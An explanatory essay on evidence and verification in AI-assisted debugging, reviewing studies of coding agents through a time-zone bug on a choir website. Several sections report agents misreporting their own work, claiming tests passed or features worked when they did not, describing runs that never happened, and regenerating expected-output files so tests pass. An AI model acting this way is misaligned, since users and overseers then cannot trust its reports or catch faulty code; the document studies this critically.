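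The closest published work to these questions is *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that researchers record, for any verdict on a patch (a proposed change to the code), who made the test and who saw it during the repair, which behaviours it covers, where the expected result came from, whether the run was sound, and who settled the final judgment. The scheme is mainly for benchmarks and repair systems, so it doesn't cover what the human in a session knew. But whether the run was sound is worth adding to the question of who made the observation, because in one early set of repair experiments on PHP, a programming language, the patched PHP interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

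### A concert on the wrong day

Suppose a choir has singers in London and New York. Its website lists a concert in London on 12 June, but the singers in New York see 11 June. The volunteer who runs the site asks an AI for help.

The site stores the date as midnight at the start of 12 June in UTC, the world's reference time, and converts it to each visitor's local time. New York is four hours behind UTC in June, so midnight becomes 8 p.m. on 11 June. London is an hour ahead, so singers there see the right date. A correct fix would store a calendar date without a time.

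The table shows what supports six claims at each of the three levels of access.

| Claim | Chat only | Supervised execution | Delegated execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singers in New York see 11 June | The volunteer has a singer's screenshot | The same screenshot | The same screenshot |
| The site stores the date as midnight UTC | The AI suspects it from the code; the volunteer prints the stored value | The agent prints the value; both read it | The agent prints the value; the volunteer reads an explanation |
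| A computer set to New York time shows the bug | The volunteer changes the setting and looks | The agent changes the setting; both read "11 June" | The agent does the same; the volunteer reads "reproduced" |
| After the fix, New York gets 12 June | The volunteer reloads the page | The agent reloads it; both read "12 June" | The agent reloads it; the volunteer reads "fixed" |
| London still gets 12 June | Nobody checks | The agent checks; both read the output | The agent checks; the volunteer reads "all tests pass" |
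| Every singer should see 12 June | The volunteer knows | The volunteer knows | The volunteer knows; the agent infers it from the request |

The two sessions differed in who checked the claim about how the site stores the date. In the chat-only session, the AI made the claim and suggested printing the stored value, but the volunteer printed it and read it, and would have noticed within a minute if the AI was wrong. In the delegated session, the agent made the claim, chose what to observe, made the observation and interpreted it. A mistake there might have gone unnoticed until a singer in New York discovered it, possibly after missing the concert.

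By contrast, the volunteer in the chat-only session didn't test the claim about London, having already changed the computer's clock settings twice and not feeling like doing it again. An agent can repeat a check like this with almost no effort, so more of the claims are supported by some observation.

### How much a passing test proves

An agent can run the program without learning anything about the fix. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why.

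Suppose that, before any test, the fix has a 0.6 probability of being correct. A correct fix passes the test with probability 0.95, allowing for the odd failure that has nothing to do with the fix. Let w be the probability that a wrong fix passes. Then:

P(correct | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × w)

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on w. If a wrong fix passes half the time, a pass raises the probability that the fix is correct from 0.6 to 0.57/0.77, or 0.74. If the test reproduces the original failure, so that a wrong fix passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.57/0.59, or 0.97. If the agent writes "tests pass" whatever happened, the message is just as likely after a wrong fix as after a correct one, so the probability stays at 0.6.

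An honest agent can also produce a worthless pass. Web servers often run on UTC, where the choir's page shows 12 June with or without the fix, so w is as high as the pass rate for correct fixes. The probability stays at 0.6 even though the agent ran the program and saw the right date.

This is why it matters whether anyone saw the test fail first. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that tests that fail before a fix and pass after it stop agents from producing plausible but incorrect patches. Often no such test exists when somebody reports a bug, so the agent has to write one.

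Agents don't seem to show a test failing before the fix and passing after it as often as one would hope. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) replayed thousands of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified by GitHub's command-line agent, using 18 models. Among the patches that edited tests, only 8.7% came from runs that recorded such a test. The share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. In 52% of the patches that edited tests, the agent made its last necessary code change before writing any of the tests it kept. All of these patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests, so the lack of a before-and-after test didn't make them wrong. The count may also miss agents that reproduced the bug in some other way, such as with a throwaway script.

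The tests were also fairly good at catching mistakes. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. If wrong fixes resembled these planted bugs, w would be about 0.32, and a pass would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.82.

In the *FeatureArc* experiment, a pass was much weaker evidence of success. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.1, whereas the two tests in the invented example multiply them by 1.9 and 19. The agents were adding features to their own earlier code, so the figure may not apply to fixing a single bug. Much of the weakness came from earlier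 mistakes that the agents hadn't noticed. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test were right.

### The agent sees more and the human sees less

When an agent can run the program, its claims can become better grounded while the human's become worse grounded. In the chat-only session, the AI could only infer from the code how the site stored the date, while the volunteer watched "11 June" change to "12 June". In the delegated session, the AI has seen the stored value, and the volunteer has read only the word "fixed". The volunteer now has *testimony* rather than output, and testimony supports a claim only as far as it matches what happened.

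The volunteer may still be better off relying on the agent's report of a strong test than personally running a weak one. Suppose the agent runs the strong test, which wrong fixes pass only 5% of the time, but sometimes reports a pass regardless of the result. If it does this one time in ten, its report raises the probability that the fix is right from 0.6 to 0.91. If it does this half the time, the report raises the probability to 0.74, the same as if the volunteer had run the weak test. The agent's report is therefore better evidence unless it reports a pass regardless of the result about half the time or more. Agents do sometimes misreport results, and a few have described runs that never took place, but on these numbers their reports would still be useful even if this happened fairly often.

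Nobody checked London in the chat-only session, so "all tests pass" gives the volunteer evidence about London they would otherwise lack, even if it is only testimony.

These objections show that worse-grounded beliefs can still be more likely to be true. The main difficulty remains that a volunteer who sees only "tests pass" can't tell whether the evidence behind it is worth 0.97, 0.74 or 0.6. The output would usually let the volunteer tell these cases apart. A run with the clock set to New York shows 11 June before the change and 12 June after it, while a run on a UTC machine shows 12 June both times.

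Execution access alone does not cause the loss either, since the volunteer could still read the output or the log. But reading it becomes optional, whereas in the chat-only session the debugging could not continue until the volunteer had run the program and copied out the result.

### What running the program can't settle

Suppose the choir's entry had been for an online rehearsal at 8 p.m. in New York on 11 June, which is midnight UTC and 1 a.m. on 12 June in London. The stored value would be the same, but 11 June would be the right date for New York, and the "fix" would break a working page. Nobody can tell from running the program whether the entry is a concert or a rehearsal, so somebody has to know what the choir intended.

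Even experts who can see exactly how two versions of a program differ may not be able to tell which is right. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which compared patches from AI systems with the developers' own fixes on the same inputs. Of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 260 behaved differently from the developers' versions in suspicious ways. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

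Production, meaning the live site with its real users and data, can behave differently from the agent's test copy. The choir's site may contain concerts that someone entered years ago in another date format, which the test copy lacks, or a singer's phone may keep showing an old version of the page. More access would help with some of this. An agent that can read the live site's logs can observe part of production, and one that controls a browser can set it to New York time and take a screenshot, though neither kind of access lets the agent see the singer's phone.

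Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems in which agents work through code. Human intent and physical conditions are not code, though code can help to estimate or act on them. They also warn that being able to run code can make an agent overconfident, because a passing test does not cover the full specification.

Mathematical proof doesn't remove this limit. A computer-checked proof establishes that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers, which is far more than a test can do, but someone still has to state the right property. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, give the example of a valid proof about a loop that adds up numbers. Its statement covers only an input of zero, so the proof leaves out every positive number. They also prepared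 12 pairs of programs with proofs, one sound and one defective in each pair, and all 24 proofs passed the checker. In separate audits, AI checked whether the statements and assumptions were the right ones, and it found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions.

### When the fix and the test share an error

Suppose the agent assumes New York is always four hours behind UTC. It fixes the concert page by adding four hours before showing the date, then writes a test with the time zone set to New York and the concert on 12 June. The test fails on the old code, which shows 11 June, and passes on the new code. But New York is five hours behind UTC in winter, so a concert on 12 December will still appear as 11 December.

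This agent did what the previous calculation seemed to support. It reproduced the failure with a test, applied a fix and reran the test, which passed. The low value of w was based on the assumption that wrong fixes would usually fail such a test, but this one was certain to pass because the agent based both the fix and the test on the same mistaken belief. Planted bugs can't reveal this problem either, because they don't come from a misunderstanding shared by the test's author.

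Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExecCritic* that asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because its blind spot can affect those too. They had one agent write the test without seeing the fix. The surrounding software accepted the test only if it failed cleanly on the original code, then froze it while a second agent worked on the repair. In one case from the web framework Django, the first patch let an empty list get past a check. The separately written test caught the error, and the repair agent corrected the patch.

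This worked only when the tests were good. With the same repair agent, tests from a weaker model reduced the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 61.2% to 57.3%, while tests from a stronger model raised it to 65.3%. Only 22.2% of the weaker model's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair. A bad test can lead the repair agent towards the wrong goal. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that two separate agents may misread the problem in the same way. For example, both may believe the statement "New York is four hours behind" in the choir's bug report.

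An earlier experiment gives some idea of how often a fix passes a generated test but is still wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) ran the hidden tests on patches that had passed a test generated by the same model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 patches failed, and for GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did. These models are now old, so the failure rates are mostly of historical interest.

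In their worked example, also from Django, a page displayed some stored data with single quotation marks when it should have used double ones. The model revised its patch until it passed a generated test containing one simple value. The hidden test also included a value that couldn't be converted to the required format. Django should have displayed that value in its original form, but the patched code showed the placeholder for an empty value. Letting the models revise their work against the generated tests produced more correct patches. However, the share of passing patches that were wrong also rose, from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

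Agents also change existing tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that agents made to performance problems in real projects. Of these, 472 (37%) changed at least one test file, but only 3 deleted tests. A subtler risk comes from files that store a program's expected output. If an agent regenerates such a file from the new program, the test will pass whatever the program now prints. Most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex touched were of this kind, largely in a single project. Regenerating them is proper when the output was supposed to change, but then someone has to check that the new output is right.

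A test can also keep passing after it stops checking anything useful. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents worked from failures, and these tests produced none.

### Compilers and colleagues give testimony too

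The best reply to this is that programmers have always depended on testimony. Few could verify a compiler's output. They trust tests that other people wrote years ago, and if a colleague says "I ran it in New York and it's fine", they don't usually ask for the output.

These sources can also be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which came from the projects' own developers. About one in five patches that had counted as solved then failed. Wu and colleagues point out that stricter tests can also reject valid alternatives. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the developers' own fix, and it corrected or removed them before counting. Even so, the human-written tests evidently let many faulty patches through. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared the assertions in tests written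 by agents and by humans, and found that agents used somewhat more weak ones, such as checks that a value merely exists. The difference was smaller than the researchers had expected.

So relying on testimony is reasonable, and most programming would be impossible without it. But programmers have learned roughly how far to trust each of these sources. A compiler applies the same rules every time, even when the task is to make the program compile, and its thousands of other users find many of its errors. A colleague has a track record, can explain what "fine" covered, and will have to deal with the consequences if the concert page is wrong again in December.

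An agent's testimony could earn similar trust, but it would need some of the same support. The easiest improvement is to have the software that runs the commands attach their output to the report. The model then can't misquote the output, though it can still misinterpret it. The report should also show the failure before the fix, and each check should be repeatable with one command so that the human can rerun a few at random.

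Fu and colleagues suggest that each change an agent makes should carry an "evidence bundle" listing the checks it ran, the assumptions it preserved, the regions it left untested and the remaining risks. This would help with the choir's winter concerts only if the agent realised that December was untested. When the agent can't see an error, someone else has to choose at least one of the observations. This could be a separate agent, as in *ExecCritic*, or a volunteer who remembers that the clocks change.

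A track record is harder to establish. People would need to know how often a given agent reports a pass when the test failed or never ran, preferably on work like their own. They would also need to know whether its errors lean towards "pass", as with the biased detectors that Woods described. These findings are specific to a model and its set-up, and both may change every few months, so last year's record may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

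A good report for the choir could be quite short. The agent might write that, with the clock set to New York, the page showed 11 June before the change and 12 June after it, attach both outputs, and add that it hadn't tested dates outside June or used a real phone. The volunteer could then ask it to test a date in December.

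## What logs of real coding sessions show

Reading a session claim by claim is slow, so researchers studying thousands of sessions have a language model label events in the logs, such as "reports a failure" or "asks for a review". They then check a sample of the labels by hand and count them all. Four large studies from 2026 use roughly this method. The people in them were working on their own projects, and no researcher chose the tasks or watched them work.

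The logs come from two kinds of session. In an *IDE session*, someone talks to an AI inside a code editor (integrated development environment, or IDE), usually turn by turn. In a *CLI session*, they work with an agent through a command-line interface (CLI) and usually hand over longer stretches of work. These two kinds only roughly match the three levels of access, since many editor assistants can run commands too.

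### Reporting the symptom and leaving the cause to the AI

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what developers type to AI assistants in their code editors. The chats were saved by SpecStory, a tool that stores a developer's AI conversations in the project folder. Some developers publish these chats on GitHub along with their code, and the study collected 74,998 messages from 899 of them, across 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

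They drew up 20 labels for what a developer might be doing in a message, and a message could have several. GPT-5 mini labelled each message based on its text, the developer's previous message and the AI's latest reply. Two researchers also labelled 400 messages by hand. Their agreement before discussion was decent (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Against their final labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.80, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

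Developers reported a failure in 24.0% of messages. In 14.8% they described a symptom ("table doesn't update until I refresh"), in 8.8% they pasted an error log, and in 3.8% they said the last fix hadn't worked. They asked the AI to check something in just 4.0% of messages, and most of those requests were to review code by reading it. In just 1.3% of all messages, they asked the AI to look at what the program did when it ran.

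The 4.0% counts only requests to the AI, so it doesn't measure how often developers check their programs. A developer who runs the program and finds that it works often has nothing to type. The failure reports also involve checking, because somebody had to see the table fail to update. These developers noticed failures and tried out repairs, and left much of the work between those steps to the AI.

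Tang and colleagues conclude that developers leave diagnosis to the AI and rarely name a cause in the code. They base this partly on reading samples of 80 messages per label, but none of the 20 labels is for a developer's own hypothesis. If the choir's volunteer worked out that the site stored midnight UTC and asked the AI to store a plain date instead, the message would probably count as a request to modify code. So we know that developers often report symptoms without a cause, but not how often they find the cause themselves.

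Some failure reports are as short as "still not working". Tang and colleagues see these as low-effort probes. If the AI recovers, the developer has avoided diagnosing the problem, and if it doesn't, the developer can add detail later. How well this works depends a lot on whether the AI can run the program. In a chat-only session, "still not working" shows that either the AI's hypothesis or its repair was wrong, but not which. An agent that can run the program can often find out for itself.

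The researchers also grouped the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages by the order of their labels. One of the six groups, which they call failure-driven debugging, contains 968 sessions (19.9%). These sessions typically began with a change to existing code that had an unexpected effect. As the sessions went on, the share of messages reporting failures rose from 44% to 60%, while the share asking for code fell from 32% to 20%. The six groups overlap heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.07 (1 would mean clearly separate groups), so 19.9% is only a rough estimate of how common such sessions are.

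Developers often pasted logs several turns in a row, and the longest run was 13 turns. The developer in that run may have been stuck in a loop where every reply was reasonable but nobody knew what was wrong with the program, or the AI may have fixed 13 different errors one after another. The labels would be the same either way, although the pair would be in control only in the second case.

Tang and colleagues warn that if the same AI diagnoses the bug, explains the code and validates the fix, it "may become the only judge" of whether the program is correct. In their data, developers reported a failure in a quarter of their messages, so they were clearly still judging what they could see. The risk seems greatest with errors that aren't on the screen yet, such as a concert date that will be wrong in December, because developers are less likely to catch them. Some developers also relied on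 the AI to keep track of its own work, asking "is your task finished?" or telling it to write its changes in a progress file.

Most of the projects were small. Two-thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) over four active days. People may well check more carefully when they work on a company's payment system. The logs also often leave out clicks, so they may not show when a developer rejected a change in the editor without commenting.

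### Wrong diagnoses and wrong reports

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an overlapping team (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then looked for points where the work had gone wrong in 20,574 sessions, 12,231 from IDEs and 8,343 from CLIs. Most of the sessions came from a new search for SpecStory logs, so they probably include many of the sessions in *Programming by Chat*.

GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of these because the log didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. The model also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, sometimes with more than one label.

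| What the agent did | All episodes | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Diagnosed the problem wrongly | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
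| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The most common cause of a wrong diagnosis was what the researchers call premature action, which accounted for 41% of cases. The agent settled on a plausible explanation before it had looked at enough of the project, much as Vessey's overconfident novices did. The 41% is approximate, because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' in only 72% of a test sample, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

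In one episode, a developer pasted errors from Netlify, a service that builds and hosts websites. The errors named particular source files, but the agent replied that those files weren't in the current project and blamed out-of-date settings at Netlify. The developer ran the build again and got errors about the same files. Searching the code that Netlify was building would have tested the agent's claim directly. Instead, the wrong diagnosis led the developer towards clearing caches and adding placeholder files.

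When agents misreported their own work, they usually said that something was finished or working when it wasn't. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including running code, and that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed. The agent may well have checked all ten items, but whatever it ran hadn't properly tested whether the feature worked.

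Misreports and faulty code occurred in the same session about 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. This is unfortunate because developers most need an accurate report when the code is faulty.

Misreports also grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of wrong diagnoses and faulty code fell. Agents were not necessarily misreporting more often, because the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. Some of the growth may also come from a shift towards CLI sessions, which have a higher share of misreports and became more common later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed IDE and CLI sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either.

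Misreports are a larger share of CLI episodes than of IDE episodes, but developers objected much less often in CLI sessions, with 0.051 episodes per user message against 0.132 in IDE sessions. Multiplying share by rate gives about 1.4 misreports per 100 user messages in CLI sessions and 2.7 in IDE sessions. For wrong diagnoses, the figures are about 0.5 and 1.7.

So CLI agents seem to do better, even though each message to them probably leads to more work. But developers can object only to what they notice, and those who read only the final report will notice less. We can't tell from the logs how much of the difference comes from better work and how much from less scrutiny. The two kinds of session also involved different agents, tasks and dates.

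### How often agents correct themselves

Tang and colleagues also recorded how the episodes ended and found a visible resolution in 1,504 of them. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. These figures don't establish that agents almost never catch their own mistakes.

The 1,504 episodes are 9.3% of the total. In the rest, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. Satisfied developers often stop typing or move on. In *Programming by Chat*, under 3% of developers' messages confirmed that something had worked, while 24.0% reported failures.

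The counting rule matters even more. An episode exists only if the developer objected, so an agent that notices its own mistake first usually leaves nothing to count. Here are four things that could happen while an agent works on the choir's website:

- The agent suspects the server's clock, checks it, finds that it is right and moves on. Nobody objects, so this isn't an episode.
- The agent says it has fixed the page. The volunteer replies that New York still sees 11 June, and the agent finds its mistake. The volunteer sees the right date and closes the laptop. This is an episode with an unknown resolution.
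- The same thing happens, except that the volunteer types "works now, thanks". This is a resolution after pushback, and it counts towards the 91.5%.
- The agent's fix will fail in December, and nobody notices during the session. This isn't an episode either.

The first could happen dozens of times in a session and the last could do the most damage, but neither affects the figure.

Feedback from the computer may help agents correct themselves, though the evidence is slight. A faulty command usually produces an error message straight away, and agents corrected about a fifth of these problems on their own, counting only episodes with a visible resolution. Tang and colleagues describe this as a fifth of all faulty-command episodes, but that can't be right, because they found only about 45 self-corrections of any kind.

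### How much of an agent's code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also covers what became of the code, which chat messages alone don't show. Its data come from a tool, made by the company Entire, that records sessions with coding agents and links them to the changes that developers commit. An early version of the dataset supplied 5,785 of the sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, so these two studies aren't independent either.

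The dataset keeps growing, and its main figures have changed a lot since the first version.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Projects | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions using Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Agent-written code that survives into commits | 44% | 59% |
| Turns in which users push back | 44% | 50% |

Other papers may give a different figure for pushback. Tang and colleagues cite 41% and list interruptions separately at 5%, whereas the 44% in the table includes interruptions. The current figure is 50%. A different mix of projects and agents may explain the increase. Pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September within the larger dataset, so developers probably didn't become harder to please.

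To measure survival, the researchers replayed every edit the agent had made and tracked each line until the commit. They then divided the number of surviving lines by the number the agent had written, including lines it later replaced itself. This makes survival a poor measure of how useful an agent is for debugging. If an agent adds a line that prints the quantity in the shopping cart, reads the result and deletes the line, the survival rate falls, even though that line may have been the most useful one in the session. Wrong code can also survive, as the repair that left one mug in the cart would have.

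Pushback doesn't measure mistakes very directly either, because it includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as well as reports that something is broken and rejections of the agent's work. A small language model labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it correctly classified 79 as pushback or not. The overall rate would still be about right if the 21 errors were evenly balanced, but it could be well off if most of them went in one direction.

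Still, if users pushed back at anything like this rate, many of them were paying attention to the results. In the first version of the dataset, people who let the agent write nearly all the code pushed back about as often as everybody else, so they were still looking at what the code did.

Baumann's team also found that the most common purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code, which fits the idea that developers ask the AI about a program instead of reading it. However, the ranking depends partly on how the researchers labeled the prompts. They gave each prompt exactly one label and split code writing into several, such as creating new code, restructuring old code and connecting systems. *Programming by Chat* treated code writing as one broad category and found it in 34.5% of messages, compared with 8.2% for questions about how the project worked.

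An AI's explanation is only a claim about the code, and a wrong one can lead the developer to misread every later result. When a developer asks for an explanation, the log doesn't show whether they then checked the answer against the code.

The dataset leaves out some of the worst sessions, because a developer who throws away everything the agent did has nothing to commit. It also overrepresents early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

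### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more sessions, about 400,000 from around 235,000 people using Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes automated runs with no human participant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, classified the sessions, and the researchers saw only totals, not individual transcripts.

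For each session, the model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Whoever decides which command to run during debugging often decides what the pair will observe. Claude made 80% of execution decisions, but we can't infer from this how often it chose the debugging commands, because the figure also covers commands that install a library, choices about files and everything to do with writing the code.

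The model also rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. The rating reflects knowledge of the subject more than of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert.

Anthropic then compared these ratings with how sessions ended. A session was a "verified success" if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions were verified successes 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job.

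The sessions most relevant to debugging are the troubled ones, which had errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. In these, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices also gave up more often. Their troubled sessions failed without anyone writing code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. One plausible reason is that experts are better at judging whether code works correctly, so they can tell the agent what is wrong with its latest attempt.

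The way the model rated expertise may exaggerate the effect. One signal was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A user who starts with a mistaken idea and gets corrected looks like a novice, and the same transcript is then used to judge whether the session succeeded. Vessey's division into experts and novices had a similar weakness.

Experts also got into trouble less often than novices, and when they did, the work had about twice the estimated value, so it was probably harder. Anthropic suggests that this difference may explain part of the gap, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious. Harder problems should make experts less likely to succeed, but novices who get stuck on something routine may be having an unusually bad session.

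"Verified" is also too strong a word for a success shown only by a commit or a passing test. The shopkeeper's bad repair, which left the warehouse packing one mug, would probably have counted as a verified success.

Over the seven months, sessions whose main purpose was to fix something broken fell from 33% to 19% of the total. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. This doesn't necessarily mean people debugged less. If the total number of sessions grew by about three-quarters, the number of fixing sessions would have stayed about the same. Each session was also labeled only by its main purpose, so the figures leave out bugs that an agent introduced and fixed while building something new.

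Better agents may still explain part of the fall. They may introduce fewer bugs or catch more of them before a person has to ask for a fix. If they catch more, some debugging has moved into the parts of a session that the human is least likely to watch.

### Deciding what to do and finding out what is true

Developers in *Programming by Chat* leave much of the diagnosis to the AI, while people using Claude Code make most of the planning decisions. Both can be true of the same session, because a person can decide what to do while the AI looks for the cause of the bug.

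Anthropic counted decisions, so its count leaves out claims about the program, such as "The site stores the date as midnight UTC." If the agent reports this and the volunteer chooses to store a plain date instead, the volunteer has made a planning decision based on a fact that came entirely from the agent. The volunteer could make every planning decision this way and still have no independent evidence about how the site works.

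The person who decides what counts as done also isn't always the one who checks it. The volunteer may decide that the job is done when singers in both cities see 12 June, but the agent may be the only one to look at both versions of the page. Conversely, a volunteer who types "still 11 June in New York" has found out something important about the program without deciding much.

None of the four studies measures who grounded each claim. Suppose the volunteer tells an agent that users in New York see the wrong date. The agent prints the stored value, sees midnight UTC, changes the code and reports that the page is fixed. The volunteer glances at the page and commits the change. *Programming by Chat* would count this as one report of a symptom. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* would count no episode, because nobody objected. *SWE-chat* would record some surviving code and no pushback. Anthropic's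 model would probably identify a planning decision by the user, several execution decisions by Claude, and a verified success.

If the agent had skipped the stored value and simply guessed the cause, nearly all of these labels would be the same.

Researchers could recover some of the missing information from agent logs. Many logs include command output, so researchers could check whether an earlier result supports each claim in an agent's report. *FeatureArc* did something similar for agents that blamed a failure on older code.

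The human's work is harder to recover from logs. *SWE-Touch*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that share a project with a human, builds on the finding that 59% of the sessions in SWE-chat contain changes the user made to the project. Those users did some of the work outside the chat. A log might show their changes, but not whether they first read the agent's output, opened the page on a phone or asked a colleague what the date should be.

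## What observing developers at work shows

A coding agent was helping a developer when it started some tests that seemed to take too long. The developer knew the project well enough to realise that the tests were failing, but didn't tell the agent and carried on by hand until the agent worked it out too. In a log, the agent would appear to have discovered the failure alone.

For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched developers at work. Observers can see someone read code in silence, run the program in another window or reject a change without comment. They can also ask people to think aloud and question them afterwards. But watching people takes a long time, so the observational studies are small, with 4 to 19 participants each.

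### Fixing real issues with an early agent

Kumar and colleagues asked 19 Microsoft developers to work on open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in open-source projects they had contributed to. The developers used the Cursor editor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most had never used a coding agent. In sessions of about an hour, they tried 33 issues and dropped four for outside reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid. They resolved 16 of the other 29 to their own satisfaction.

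Much of what these developers did would not have appeared in a chat log. They read existing code themselves in 24 of the 33 issues, and in 21 they ran tests, examined output or debugged by hand. Silent rejections of the agent's code changes were less common, since developers rejected only about 10% of changes and usually asked for improvements instead.

Developers who handed the AI a whole issue at once succeeded 38% of the time, while those who split the issue into steps and got each one right before moving on succeeded 83% of the time. The developers chose their own approach, so the gap doesn't measure how much splitting up the work would help everyone. Somebody who can divide a repair into sensible steps already understands much of the problem, and the developers who worked in steps were also more likely to read the existing code.

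Developers didn't succeed more often when they tested or debugged by hand. They resolved 10 of the 19 issues where they did, and 6 of the 10 where they didn't. This is weak evidence against testing, because people probably test more when something is going wrong. An issue also counted as a success if the developer was satisfied with the fix, and it is easier to be satisfied with a fix you haven't tested.

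Bugs were the hardest kind of issue. Developers fixed all 5 that involved only the user interface, where they could judge a fix by looking at the screen, but only 5 of the other 13. Several developers complained that the agent was poor at debugging. In one session, it ran unrequested tests, which deleted the log the developer was reading.

One developer lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change as soon as anyone called the change wrong. An agent that does this can't offer the rival plans that Flor and Hutchins's two programmers gave each other. Another developer avoided this problem by asking open questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences. That developer solved the issue and learned of some unnecessary checks in the code.

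### What "control" looked like in 2025

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues tested the idea that programmers now "vibe code", meaning they trust the AI and hardly look at the code. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience work for 45 minutes each, on tasks and with tools the developers chose. They also surveyed 99 experienced developers.

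Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, all working outside their usual field, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code, but they closely monitored its decisions and the running program. Two of them refused extra software the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger on AI-written code that wasn't working properly. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the project fitted together. Developers also kept the work in small pieces, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, even when the overall plan had 70 steps.

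In the survey, 12 people thought agents were suitable for debugging in general and 8 thought they were unsuitable. For simple debugging, the split was 12 to 3. The respondents were probably keener on AI than most, because Huang and colleagues found them through AI-related projects on GitHub.

Reviewing every change can mean very different amounts of checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Most were very experienced, and 12 worked at one large technology company. One developer had just released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

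The people interviewed had developed several shortcuts for checking the agent's work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and they trusted it more when they knew less about the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review. That is fair, but trusting the agent more on unfamiliar subjects is a problem, because developers then check less where they are least able to notice a mistake.

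### Who understands the result

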